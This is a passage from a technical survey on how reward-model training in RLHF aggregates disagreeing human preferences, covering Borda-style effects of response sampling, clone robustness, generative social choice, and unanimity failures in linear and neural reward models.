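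The threshold depends on how often C appears, not on how the rest of the sample divides between A and B. C's frequency matters because B beats C every time, while A beats it only 55% of the time. With C at 5% of the sample and A and B equally common, A scores about 0.10 points above B in the best fit, whereas B led by 0.53 when all three were equally common. At the threshold, with A and B at 45% each, comparisons between A and B are 4.5 times as common as each of the other two kinds, which matches the tipping point for uneven comparison counts in the previous section.

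All 100 raters prefer B to C, so a developer might reasonably discard answers like C before paying anyone to label them. Doing so would move A to the top. The reference policy usually generates the responses for comparison, so the model's behaviour before feedback training helps determine which answer the training favours.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, emphasise that this problem persists with infinite data and complete coverage of the responses. In their example, two equally common types of rater assign these utilities:

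| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The first two responses have equal shares in the sample. Raising the share of y₃ from 2% to 4% changes the preferred response from y₂ to y₁, although y₂ has the highest average utility in both cases. The Borda scores of y₁ and y₂ differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point before and after the change, so a policy trained with a moderate KL penalty would hardly change.

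Their survey example involves a larger change in the sample. They used 5,101 answers to a Pew Research Center question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else would value each answer. When every answer was equally likely to appear as a competitor, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score. Shifting a fifth of that probability between answers changed the winner. The example shows that real disagreement can be close enough for sampling to matter. Because it uses survey options and estimated utilities, it doesn't show how often this happens with chatbot responses.

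With majority labels, a Condorcet winner stays on top whatever the sampling shares are, although the order of the responses below it can still change. It beats every sampled competitor except its own copies, with which it ties, and every other response loses to it, so it has the largest share of majority wins. In the example, A would stay on top at any value of c. The other drawbacks of majority labels would remain.

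### Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt usually cluster around a few substantive answers, which recur with different phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of each answer that raters see depends largely on accidents of sampling and filtering, but it changes the shares that determine the Borda scores.

With one copy each of A, B and C, B ranks first. If eight paraphrases of A are added, and raters regard them as equal to the original, C falls to one response in eleven, or about 9%, and A moves to the top. Adding eight paraphrases of B instead also puts A first, because each one is another opponent that A beats 55 to 45 and B only ties with.

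A similar problem arises in elections when two similar candidates split a vote that either could have won alone. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other, and proposed that removing one clone should not change the result, except that a remaining clone may win in its place. Borda fails this test, unlike instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule, which compares candidates through chains of majority victories.

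Replacing Borda with one of these rules would solve the problem of perfect clones, but perfect clones are rare. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. He therefore studied near-clones, pairs that all but a small share of voters rank next to each other. However small that share is, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all fail even a weak requirement when there are four or more candidates, namely that at least one of the two near-clones can be removed without changing the outcome.

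Delemazure's counterexamples are very close elections. In the one against ranked pairs and Schulze, every contest except the one between the near-clones has a margin of at most 12 votes, however many people vote. If there is a Condorcet winner, any rule that always elects it meets the weak requirement, because at least one of the near-clones is not the winner, and removing that one leaves the Condorcet winner in place. Delemazure also examined real votes, including 2,581 groups in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written for them. Across his data sets, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but these rules may still work well in practice.

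For a reward model, it makes more sense to ask for stable scores than for a stable winner, since a winner can change after a tiny movement in the scores. Procaccia and colleagues measure similarity by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents texts. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

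- The new response and the one it resembles get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the developer knows the exact win rates, so it separates the effect of duplication from the effect of more data.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails this test even when the new response is an exact copy. The proof uses three groups of raters, with 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, whose preferences over responses X, Y and Z form a cycle. This table gives the win rate of each response in the rows against each response in the columns, and the total before and after a copy of Z joins the list:

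| | X | Y | Z | Total | Total with a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

X has the highest total at first. Adding a copy of Z puts Y ahead, because Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to it. Since the copy is at distance zero from Z, no choice of ε can prevent this change.

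Merging identical responses before training would fix this case, but it would not work for paraphrases. The developer would need to choose a cut-off distance for merging them, and scores would still jump when a response crossed it.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues instead reduce the weight of responses that have close neighbours. They choose a bounded region S of the embedding space to stand for all possible responses. The weight w(y) is the fraction of S that lies nearer to y than to any other response in the data. They then minimise a weighted version of the Bradley-Terry loss:

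$$\mathcal{L}_w(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy and the original together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 the original had alone.

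A cluster of paraphrases therefore has about the same total influence however many members it has. If raters also judge similar responses similarly, adding a paraphrase to the data barely changes the loss function or the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones. Their bound on the change in scores is proportional to the square root of the distance between the clones, so making a paraphrase 100 times closer to the original makes the bound ten times smaller.

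The weighted method ranks responses by Σ_z w(z)P(y ≻ z), which is the Borda formula with each response's share of the space in place of its share of the sample. The 10% threshold therefore still applies in the 55–45 population. B ranks first if C's region takes up more than 10% of S, and A ranks first if it takes up less. The ranking now depends on the shape of the embedding space and only slightly on paraphrases.

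Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then simulated three types of rater, in the same proportions and with the same cycle of preferences as in the proof. A second data set added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were near-clones of the ones about food. With 1,000 comparisons in each set, ordinary training gave romance the highest average score on the first set and art the highest on the second. Weighted training gave roughly the same scores on both. The experiment confirms that the effect can also occur in a neural network trained on text, but the raters were simulated and their preferences were chosen to produce it. Procaccia and colleagues state clearly that the experiment does not show how common the problem is.

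The guarantee assumes that, for every rater, the difference in utility between two responses is at most a fixed multiple K of the distance between their embeddings. This is a strong assumption, because adding the word "not" to medical advice may barely move its embedding but would greatly change how raters judge it. The theorem could still hold with a very large K, but then only extremely close responses would count as clones. The weights do not ensure that the embedding separates responses people judge differently.

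The choice of S also matters, because the method measures a region's importance by its volume, even if no sensible answer falls inside it. In the Paris experiment, S was a unit cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results. The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but each generated description appeared in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses before training. This would give more comparisons per alternative, but someone must then decide which responses belong together.

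Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that the individual weights behave erratically. In the square, the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025. As the near-copy moves along the edge towards the original, the original's weight falls towards zero, then jumps to 0.1875 when the two coincide and share their region equally. This is consistent with the robustness theorem, which requires only the pair's total weight to be stable. With limited data, though, labels on one of two almost identical answers could count about 16 times as much as labels on the other, for no good reason.

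Berriaud and Wattenhofer developed a smoother alternative, mainly for combining the tasks in AI benchmarks. It credits each item with the space within a certain radius and splits any overlap equally between the items that cover it. Items close together get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of one item barely changes the weights of distant items. The user must still supply the distance measure.

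### Asking a language model for new alternatives

Reweighting corrects for an uneven sample, but it cannot add a good answer that is missing from the sample. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to search for new alternatives during the decision process. The goal is to summarise the opinions of n people in a slate of k statements, chosen from all possible statements.

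Each participant i has a utility u_i(s) for every possible statement s. The procedure has access to these utilities only through two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query takes a participant and a statement, and returns that participant's utility for it.
- A generative query takes a group of participants and a number m, and returns the statement that maximises the m-th highest utility in the group.

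If m equals the size of the group, the generative query finds the statement that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied member. With a smaller m, it can leave some members' preferences out and find a statement that the rest like.

Suppose there are n participants and k statements to choose, and n is divisible by k. The procedure finds the statement that maximises the (n/k)-th highest utility among all participants and adds it to the slate. It assigns to that statement the n/k participants who like it most, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining participants. With 100 participants and five statements, each round assigns 20 people to a statement.

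Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that for any group of at least n/k people, which is large enough to deserve a statement of its own, there is no possible statement and utility level such that every member would value that statement at or above the level but values their assigned statement below it.

To see why the procedure guarantees this, suppose that such a group exists. At the start of the first round that assigns one of its members to a statement, the whole group is still available, so the generative query could return the group's preferred statement, which at least n/k people value at or above the level. At least n/k people must therefore value the statement it does return at or above the level too. Everyone assigned in that round then values their statement at or above the level, including the member of the group,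 which contradicts the assumption.

The classical guarantee recovered here is justified representation, which comes from the theory of committee elections where voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. It requires that the committee not leave a large enough group entirely unrepresented if its members all approve of the same candidate. Fish and colleagues strengthen this guarantee and extend it to degrees of approval and to every possible statement, rather than only the candidates on a ballot.

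This assumes perfect answers to queries about the entire population, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that with 100 participants and five statements, no procedure whose generative queries cover at most 16 people can guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it makes. The proof relies on an artificial population in which every small group has its own narrowly popular statement. If opinions have more structure, random samples of participants are enough, and the sample size needed does not grow with the population.

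Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and used GPT-4o to answer both kinds of query. Its predictions of how participants would rate unseen statements were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. They could not check directly whether the generative queries found the best statements, because nobody knows what those are.

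They then showed the five statements to a new sample of 100 people and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead read all the survey responses and wrote five statements directly, the figure was 78, so most of the success does not depend on the procedure.

Fish and colleagues tested how well each slate represented people by comparing it with the five statements on the other. A violation would need a group of 20 people who all preferred some other statement in the required sense. The largest group with such a preference had five members for their own slate and nine for the simpler one. These results are some evidence of representation, but they do not prove that either slate meets the condition, since a better statement might exist that neither method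 produced.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also write their own statements and vote on them alongside the generated slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of these statements revealed a violation. This check is an ordinary vote over a finite list and does not depend on the language model's predictions being right.

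## One scoring function for everything: how unanimity can fail

If every voter prefers y to z, every standard voting rule ranks y above z. A trained reward model may fail to do so, even if every rater has ranked every response and the developer trains on all pairs equally.

The earlier results assume that training can give each response any score. If all pairs of responses are compared equally often, training then follows the Borda rule, which satisfies unanimity. When the scores depend on shared parameters, training can't set them independently, because raising one response's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects the axioms.

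### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues study a very simple reward model with shared parameters. Each response y has a list of d numerical features, x_y, such as its embedding, and its score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot x_y=\theta_1x_{y,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{y,d}$$

This describes a developer who trains only the final layer and leaves the embedding network unchanged. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum, but with their own weights. A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it. **Linear social choice** is the problem of combining the raters' rankings into one feasible ranking.

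When there are many more responses than features, most rankings are not feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is length, the reward model can rank the longest or the shortest response first, but never the middle one. Only two of the six possible rankings are feasible.

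This restriction can keep a Condorcet winner out of first place. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a compromise response has the value ¼ on each of three features. Six extreme responses each have the value 1 or −1 on one feature and zero on the others. Each of three raters cares almost entirely about a different feature, and so ranks a different extreme response first and the compromise second. The compromise therefore beats every rival by at least two votes to one. But no choice of θ can put it first, because its score is a quarter of the sum of the three weights in θ. That is always less than the largest weight (ignoring signs), which is the score of one of the extreme responses.

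Ge and colleagues therefore require a rule to return the majority ranking only when that ranking is feasible. Unanimity needs no such condition, because each rater's own ranking is feasible by assumption and agrees with every unanimous preference. A rule could satisfy unanimity by copying any single rater. If training violates unanimity, the cause is how it combines the raters' preferences.

### A worked counterexample

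Suppose responses have two features, detail and accuracy. Sixty raters have weights (1, 1), so they value both equally. Forty have weights (−1, 0), so they prefer less detail and do not care about accuracy. The responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them a, b, c and the smaller group c, b, a.

Raters split 60–40 on every pair, so the gap between a and b affects the Bradley-Terry loss in the same way as the gap between b and c, and the best fit makes the two gaps equal. But a leads b by θ₁, and b leads c by θ₁ + θ₂, so the gaps can be equal only if θ₂ is zero. The fitted weights are about (0.27, 0), so accuracy doesn't affect the reward, although 60 raters value it and nobody objects to it.

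These weights reverse every comparison on which the two groups agree. Both groups prefer one response to another only if it loses some detail and gains more in accuracy. The reward model's score reflects only the loss of detail, so the response both groups prefer scores lower.

The responses a, b and c contain no such comparison, because the groups disagree about every pair. Ge and colleagues create one by adding a slightly shifted copy of each response. Here a′ and b′ have 0.01 less detail than the originals, and c′ has 0.01 less detail than c and 0.02 more accuracy. Bradley-Terry training on all 15 pairs gives these scores:

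| Response | Features | Utility to the 60 | Utility to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.281 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All 100 raters prefer c′ to c, but the reward model ranks c above c′. The fitted weights are now about (0.259, 0.024), so the unanimous pair has raised the weight on accuracy slightly, but not enough to rank c′ above c. As the copies move closer to the originals, the loss approaches four times the loss for a, b and c alone, plus a constant. The best weights therefore approach (0.27, 0), and the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order for any small enough shift.

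Pairwise majority consistency also fails. The majority ranking is the larger group's ranking (a, a′, b, b′, c′, c), which is feasible, but training returns a different one. This failure is less surprising because the Borda rule also violates the axiom. Even if the reward model could give each response any score, the same labels would not produce the majority ranking, but c′ would rank well above c, with Borda scores of 0.52 and 0.32.

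Nasipuri and colleagues report that one parameter vector in the proof published by Ge and colleagues has an incorrect value, and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. The error appears to be in the weights of the larger group. The published proof shifts the copy of c by −ε on the first feature and δε on the second, with δ below 1, and a rater with weights (1, 1) would dislike that change. Weights of (1, k), with k greater than 1/δ, give the ranking that the proof needs. For Bradley-Terry training, keeping the weights (1, 1) and using a larger shift on the second feature, as in the table, is enough.

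The theorem covers far more than Bradley-Terry training. Let N(y ≻ z) be the number of raters who prefer y to z, and consider any method that minimises

$$\sum_{y\neq z}N(y\succ z)\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z)-r_\theta(y)\big).$$

The function ℓ penalises the reward model according to how far it scores the less preferred response above the preferred one. Ge and colleagues assume that a tie does not have the lowest possible penalty, and that ℓ is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. They prove that every method using such a function violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency for some set of responses and raters. The theorem covers the logistic loss of Bradley-Terry training, as well as the exponential and hinge losses, which are also common in machine learning. A developer cannot avoid this result by switching between these losses or by collecting more labels, since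 the theorem already assumes that every rater has ranked all the responses.

### Score separation as a limited budget

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains more clearly why this happens. It begins with a single rater, which rules out disagreement between raters, and fixes the length of the weight vector θ at one.

In one version of their example, the rater has weights (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The rater ranks them a, c, b. θ ranks c above b only if it points more than 45 degrees above the horizontal axis. The rater's own weights point 63 degrees above the axis, but the direction that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is only about 3 degrees above it. The differences a − b and a − c are long and nearly horizontal, while c − b is very short. Turning θ from 3 degrees to 63 would cut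 a's lead over b from about 1 to 0.45, and would move c only from 0.09 points below b to 0.04 above it. The loss is therefore lower when the model separates a from the other two as widely as it can, even though it then ranks b above c.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a finite "budget". A comparison uses more of it if it is frequent or if its difference vector is long.

Ordinary training sets no such limit explicitly, and with one consistent rater it could keep increasing the weights until every pair was in the right order. Disagreement between raters creates a limit, because the loss then penalises a large gap in either direction. When 60 raters prefer y and 40 prefer z, the best gap for that pair alone is about 0.41 points. If the feature differences between disputed responses together span the feature space, no weight can grow without increasing the loss on some pair.

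In the example with detail and accuracy, the disputed differences (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) almost completely determine both weights. The difference between c′ and c has a length of only 0.02, so getting it wrong carries almost no penalty.

### More flexible scoring functions

Since the linear reward model seems too rigid, a natural remedy is a more flexible function. Hollender and Kraiczy tested this with raters whose preferences were still linear, so the reward model could represent any individual rater perfectly.

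They first show that, for polynomial scoring functions of any fixed degree k, training violates both axioms on some set of k(k + 1) + 2 responses with two features. That is four responses for a linear function and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten. In this construction, two-thirds of the raters care only about the first feature and one-third only about the second, and both groups prefer higher values. The theorem holds for any strictly convex, differentiable loss that has a lower bound and is increasing at zero.

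Yet the fitted polynomial is close to −x₁ − x₂, so it falls when either feature improves. This can happen because, in all but one of the responses, more of the first feature always comes with less of the second. Hollender and Kraiczy place these responses so that −x₁ − x₂ gives them exactly the scores that training would produce if each response's score could be set separately. They use enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree gives these scores. Then they add a response that is slightly better than one of the others on both features, and the fitted polynomial scores it lower.

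A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two, training can violate unanimity when the parameters are restricted to some finite bound. The number of responses in the example used in the proof grows roughly with the cube of the width.

The theorem for these networks covers only unanimity, but pairwise majority consistency fails in the same example. One group in the construction has two-thirds of the votes, so its ranking is the majority ranking. That ranking agrees with every unanimous preference, while the trained network's ranking violates one, so the two must differ. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that unanimity also fails for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed size.

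All these results fix the size of the function before the responses are chosen, so they show that no fixed amount of flexibility is enough for every data set. If the responses are given first, a flexible enough function can score each one freely, and unanimity returns. Even a linear function can do so if there are at most d + 1 responses and their features are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three responses on a line.

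### Choosing a feasible ranking directly

With unrestricted scores, training on majority verdicts satisfies both axioms. Ge and colleagues show that with linear reward models, this training still returns the majority ranking whenever that ranking is feasible, but that every linear rule that uses only the majority verdicts violates unanimity for some set of raters.

Their proof uses another compromise response that no linear reward can rank first, this time with four features, eight extreme responses and five raters. The compromise beats every other response by majority, so any feasible ranking must put at least one response that loses to it above it. For any such response, Ge and colleagues can construct rankings for the five raters that produce the same majority results but in which all five prefer the compromise. A rule that uses only majority results gives the same ranking whether three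 raters or all five prefer the compromise, so it can violate a unanimous preference.

They therefore designed a rule that also uses the list of unanimous pairs, **Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity**. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the remaining response with the highest Copeland score that some θ can rank there while matching all earlier choices and every unanimous preference. Such a response always exists, because each rater's own ranking satisfies all the unanimous preferences.

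The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks first any response that a majority of raters rank first, and a response in first place stays there if a rater moves it up. In the worked example, it returns the ranking of the 60 raters, with c′ above c. The 40 who disagree have no influence on the result, and a minority of 49 would have none either.

The rule violates separability, which requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of raters, it also produces that ranking for the combined group. Copeland already violates separability in ordinary elections. Ge and colleagues also examined a linear version of the Kemeny rule, which chooses the feasible ranking that disagrees with the raters on the fewest pairs. Linear Kemeny satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but violates unanimity, which the ordinary Kemeny rule satisfies. Adding unanimity as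 a constraint makes linear Kemeny violate separability.

To use Leximax Copeland, a developer would have to abandon ordinary loss minimisation. For n responses, the rule requires solving on the order of n² linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. It does not need complete rankings, but the developer must know which pairs everyone agrees on and which response the majority prefers in every pair, or estimate both by sampling. The rule outputs a ranking, and many choices of θ give the same ranking with very different gaps between the scores. Policy training depends on those gaps, so the developer would need some other way to set them.

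The rule also depends on the assumption that every rater's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no θ agrees with all the unanimous preferences, the rule cannot fill even the first position and returns nothing.

### Spreading comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss function and change the data. If frequent and long comparisons use up the budget, a developer could try to balance them.

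In their idealised setting, the difference vectors between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. They prove that a linear reward model trained on such data satisfies unanimity for every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared. This holds if at least two raters have different directions and the loss is convex, differentiable, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero.

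The proof relies on symmetry. When the comparisons are evenly spread, each rater's part of the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that rater's weights. A smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ gives the wrong order for some difference that every rater likes. Tilting θ towards that difference, without changing its length, can reduce its angle to every rater's weights at once. Every rater's part of the loss then falls, so the original θ was not the best fit.

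Even when the directions of the comparisons are evenly spread, unanimity can fail if comparisons tend to be longer in some directions than in others. The lengths may vary, as long as their distribution is the same in every direction.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails with perfectly balanced data. If 51% of raters care only about one feature and 49% only about another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the 51% completely, but training gives the two features nearly equal weight. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that violating the axiom is a defect, because satisfying it would make the reward model switch from one group's view to the other's when a few people changed their minds. Their doubt seems reasonable when each group has a legitimate interest. It also counts against Leximax Copeland, which makes this kind of switch.

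A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. Covering every direction is much harder. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough in practice. They also ask whether evenness can be meaningfully defined in an embedding space. The clone-resistant weights in the previous section have the same problem.

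### Adding a correction to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumptions about the raters or about the choice of comparisons. They add an adjustable correction, or slack, s_y to the linear score of each response, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\;\sum_y|s_y|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot(x_y-x_z)+s_y-s_z\ge\gamma$$

The constraint applies to every pair where a majority prefers y to z, and γ is a small margin that rules out ties. Each weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1. When the majority preferences form cycles, the method orders the responses by their number of majority losses and drops the majority preferences that contradict this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response always has fewer losses.

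A solution always exists, since the corrections alone can produce any ranking. With θ at zero and the corrections for n responses spaced γ apart around zero, their absolute values add up to γ⌊n²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four responses, for example, need corrections of 1.5γ, 0.5γ, −0.5γ and −1.5γ, for a total of 4γ. The smallest possible total is therefore at most γ⌊n²/4⌋, and Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that require at least half of that. In those cases the features are nearly useless, so the ranking comes almost entirely from the corrections.

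The corrections have one serious drawback, which is that they exist only for responses in the training data. For new responses, only θ is available. A second version of the method therefore also charges θ for each pair it fails to separate by the margin without help from the corrections. If κ is the weight on this charge, M the number of constrained pairs and Δ the largest distance between the features of two responses in such a pair, the total correction is at most

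$$\min\Big\{\gamma\big\lfloor\tfrac{n^2}{4}\big\rfloor+\kappa\gamma M,\;\big(\gamma+\Delta\sqrt d\big)\big\lfloor\tfrac{n^2}{4}\big\rfloor\Big\}.$$

A larger κ thus raises the limit on the corrections, but only up to the second expression, which does not depend on κ.

Nasipuri and colleagues tried this on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups to deliberate about. In each group, five people ranked four statements. The experiment used 500 questions at a time, or 2,000 statements, each with a 768-feature embedding. Linear Bradley-Terry training reversed 17.51% of the majority and unanimous preferences. Without the corrections, θ reversed 1.39%, which is the fall of 16.12 percentage points that they highlight.

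The improvement is less impressive on closer inspection. They counted violations on the same statements that they had used for fitting. Four statements per question give three independent differences, or 1,500 in all, and a model with 768 weights can match about half of those exactly, whatever the raters said. They also stopped Bradley-Terry training after at most 100 steps, so it may not have reached its minimum. When they compressed the embeddings to fewer features, much of the advantage disappeared:

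| Features | All violations, Bradley-Terry | All violations, second version | Unanimity violations, Bradley-Terry | Unanimity violations, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.71% | 23.48% | 8.34% | 9.26% |
| 250 | 23.91% | 20.60% | 6.29% | 8.04% |
| 500 | 20.50% | 13.31% | 3.34% | 5.07% |
| 768 | 17.51% | 1.39% | 2.24% | 0.44% |

The last two columns give violations as a share of the unanimous pairs only. With 150, 250 or 500 features, ordinary Bradley-Terry training violated unanimous preferences less often than the method designed to enforce them. One likely reason is that the second version gives unanimous pairs no more weight than narrow majorities, while the Bradley-Terry loss counts every rater, so a 5–0 vote counts more than a 3–2 vote.

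### Whether the failure matters in practice

The worked example is contrived. The reward model scores c′ only 0.002 points below c, which changes their relative odds by about 2% when the KL weight is 0.1. Training would rank the pair correctly if the shifts were 0.05 on detail and 0.10 on accuracy instead of 0.01 and 0.02. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and offer a way to compare methods.

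But the failure can also happen without near-duplicates. They make the agreed comparison short, and according to the budget explanation, making it rare should also work. Suppose that the agreed pair belongs to another prompt, and that one response has one unit less detail and two units more accuracy than the other. The developer collects 200 times as many labels on each of the three disputed pairs, so the agreed pair accounts for about one label in 600. Training then scores the response that everyone prefers about 0.13 points below the other. With a KL weight of 0.1, the odds against it are almost four times what they would be with equal scores. The reversal disappears once the agreed pair accounts for more than about one label in 290.

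This example still has only two features, and the disputed pairs determine both weights. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features. If a consensus depends on features that the disputes do not involve, training can raise the weights on those features without affecting the disputed pairs, so the conflict does not arise. The risk is greatest when people agree about something that rarely comes up and the reward model represents it with the same features as something they often argue about.

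Unanimity violations also occur with real raters in the Habermas Machine data, but the cause may be different. In the theorems, some setting of the reward model would respect every unanimous preference, but training chooses another. With real rankings there may be no such setting, in which case the violations come from the limits of the features, not from a flaw in how training combines opinions. Nasipuri and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

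Another objection is that large groups almost never agree completely. If 95% of people prefer y to z, five random raters will all prefer y about 77% of the time, but 100 raters will do so less than 1% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this point and consider the axiom more relevant when a few written principles replace the voters. In small groups of people, though, unanimity is fairly common. The violation rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that the five participants agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with the 6% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

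The same failure can occur when raters are nearly unanimous. In the worked example, only the labels on c′ and c favour ranking that pair correctly. If one of the 100 raters preferred c, those labels would favour the correct ranking slightly less, so the reward model would still rank c above c′. A reward model can therefore rank a pair against the preference of 99% of raters, and a majority that large can exist in a population of any size.

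## Unseen responses, unseen people and the choice of representation

The axioms of social choice theory concern the alternatives on the ballot and the people who voted. A reward model could satisfy them on all its training data and still violate them on most of what it later scores. Users write new prompts, the policy generates new responses, and most of the people affected never labelled any data.

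### New responses, new prompts and new people

Dai and Fleisig divide preference modelling into deciding how to combine preferences and extending the result to new cases. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on the second problem.

New responses get their scores from their resemblance to old ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how this happens in the usual kind of reward model, which computes a weighted sum of a response's embedding h(x, y). Suppose a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ on prompt x, and training adjusts only the weights in the sum. One small step on that label changes the score of any other prompt and response by

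$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=s\;h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where s is positive and is larger when the model predicted the label badly. The score rises if the embedding of the unseen response lines up better with the chosen response than with the rejected one. In an election, a vote between two candidates adds nothing to the total of someone who was not standing. Here, one label moves the score of almost every response that anyone could write.

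How well this works depends on the type of reward model. DPO computes scores from the policy's own probabilities, which depend on the exact words in a response. Razin and colleagues trained the usual type of reward model and the DPO type on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The training data used four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both types ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the usual type was still 100% accurate, but the DPO type was about 2% accurate, so it nearly always scored the disagreeing responses higher. With more varied chat data and models of up to eight billion parameters, the usual type again did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but the DPO type did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects such as mathematics and code.

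The same formula covers new prompts, since x̄ can differ from x, but a good response to one prompt may be a bad one to another. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with sets of four responses in different styles, pairing each response with prompts that call for its style. Four reward models of about eight billion parameters averaged between 65% and 70%. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, argue that fixed test sets cover too few prompts to reveal such failures. They instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for cases where two reward models disagree, and ask a judge to decide between them.

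New people pose a different problem. The reward model r(x, y) has no input for the person, so it gives everyone the same scores and suits new people only to the extent that the raters' win rates match those of the wider population. Some researchers therefore give each person a separate reward function. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), each person's reward function is a weighted sum of shared features, and the model infers a newcomer's from a few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests a related method on 1,287 participants in PRISM, with half of them kept out of the main training. Personalisation avoids aggregation where people can have different answers, but it doesn't help when everyone has to share one policy.

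### Axioms for alternatives nobody has judged

Dai and Fleisig restate three axioms so that they apply to unseen cases. As in linear social choice, a voter with weights θ_i has utility θ_i · a for an alternative with features a, but the voters now come from a larger population. A voting rule is a function f that scores every possible a.

Their version of unanimity includes a margin, ε, because tiny preferences may not matter. If every voter in the population values a above a′ by more than ε, then f(a) must exceed f(a′) by more than ε. In the previous section's worked example, all 100 raters preferred c′ to c, but each gained only 0.01 in utility, so the definition would allow that reversal if ε is 0.01 or more. It would still forbid the reversal of the rarely compared pair, where everyone gained a full unit, if ε is less than 1. The definition also assumes that scores and utilities have the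 same units, which pairwise choices alone do not establish.

For a linear reward model with weights w, there is a simple test of unanimity on unseen responses. Take ε = 0, and suppose that any combination of features can occur and that at least one change would please everyone. Then f respects every unanimous preference exactly when

$$w=\sum_i c_i\,\theta_i,\qquad c_i\ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}.$$

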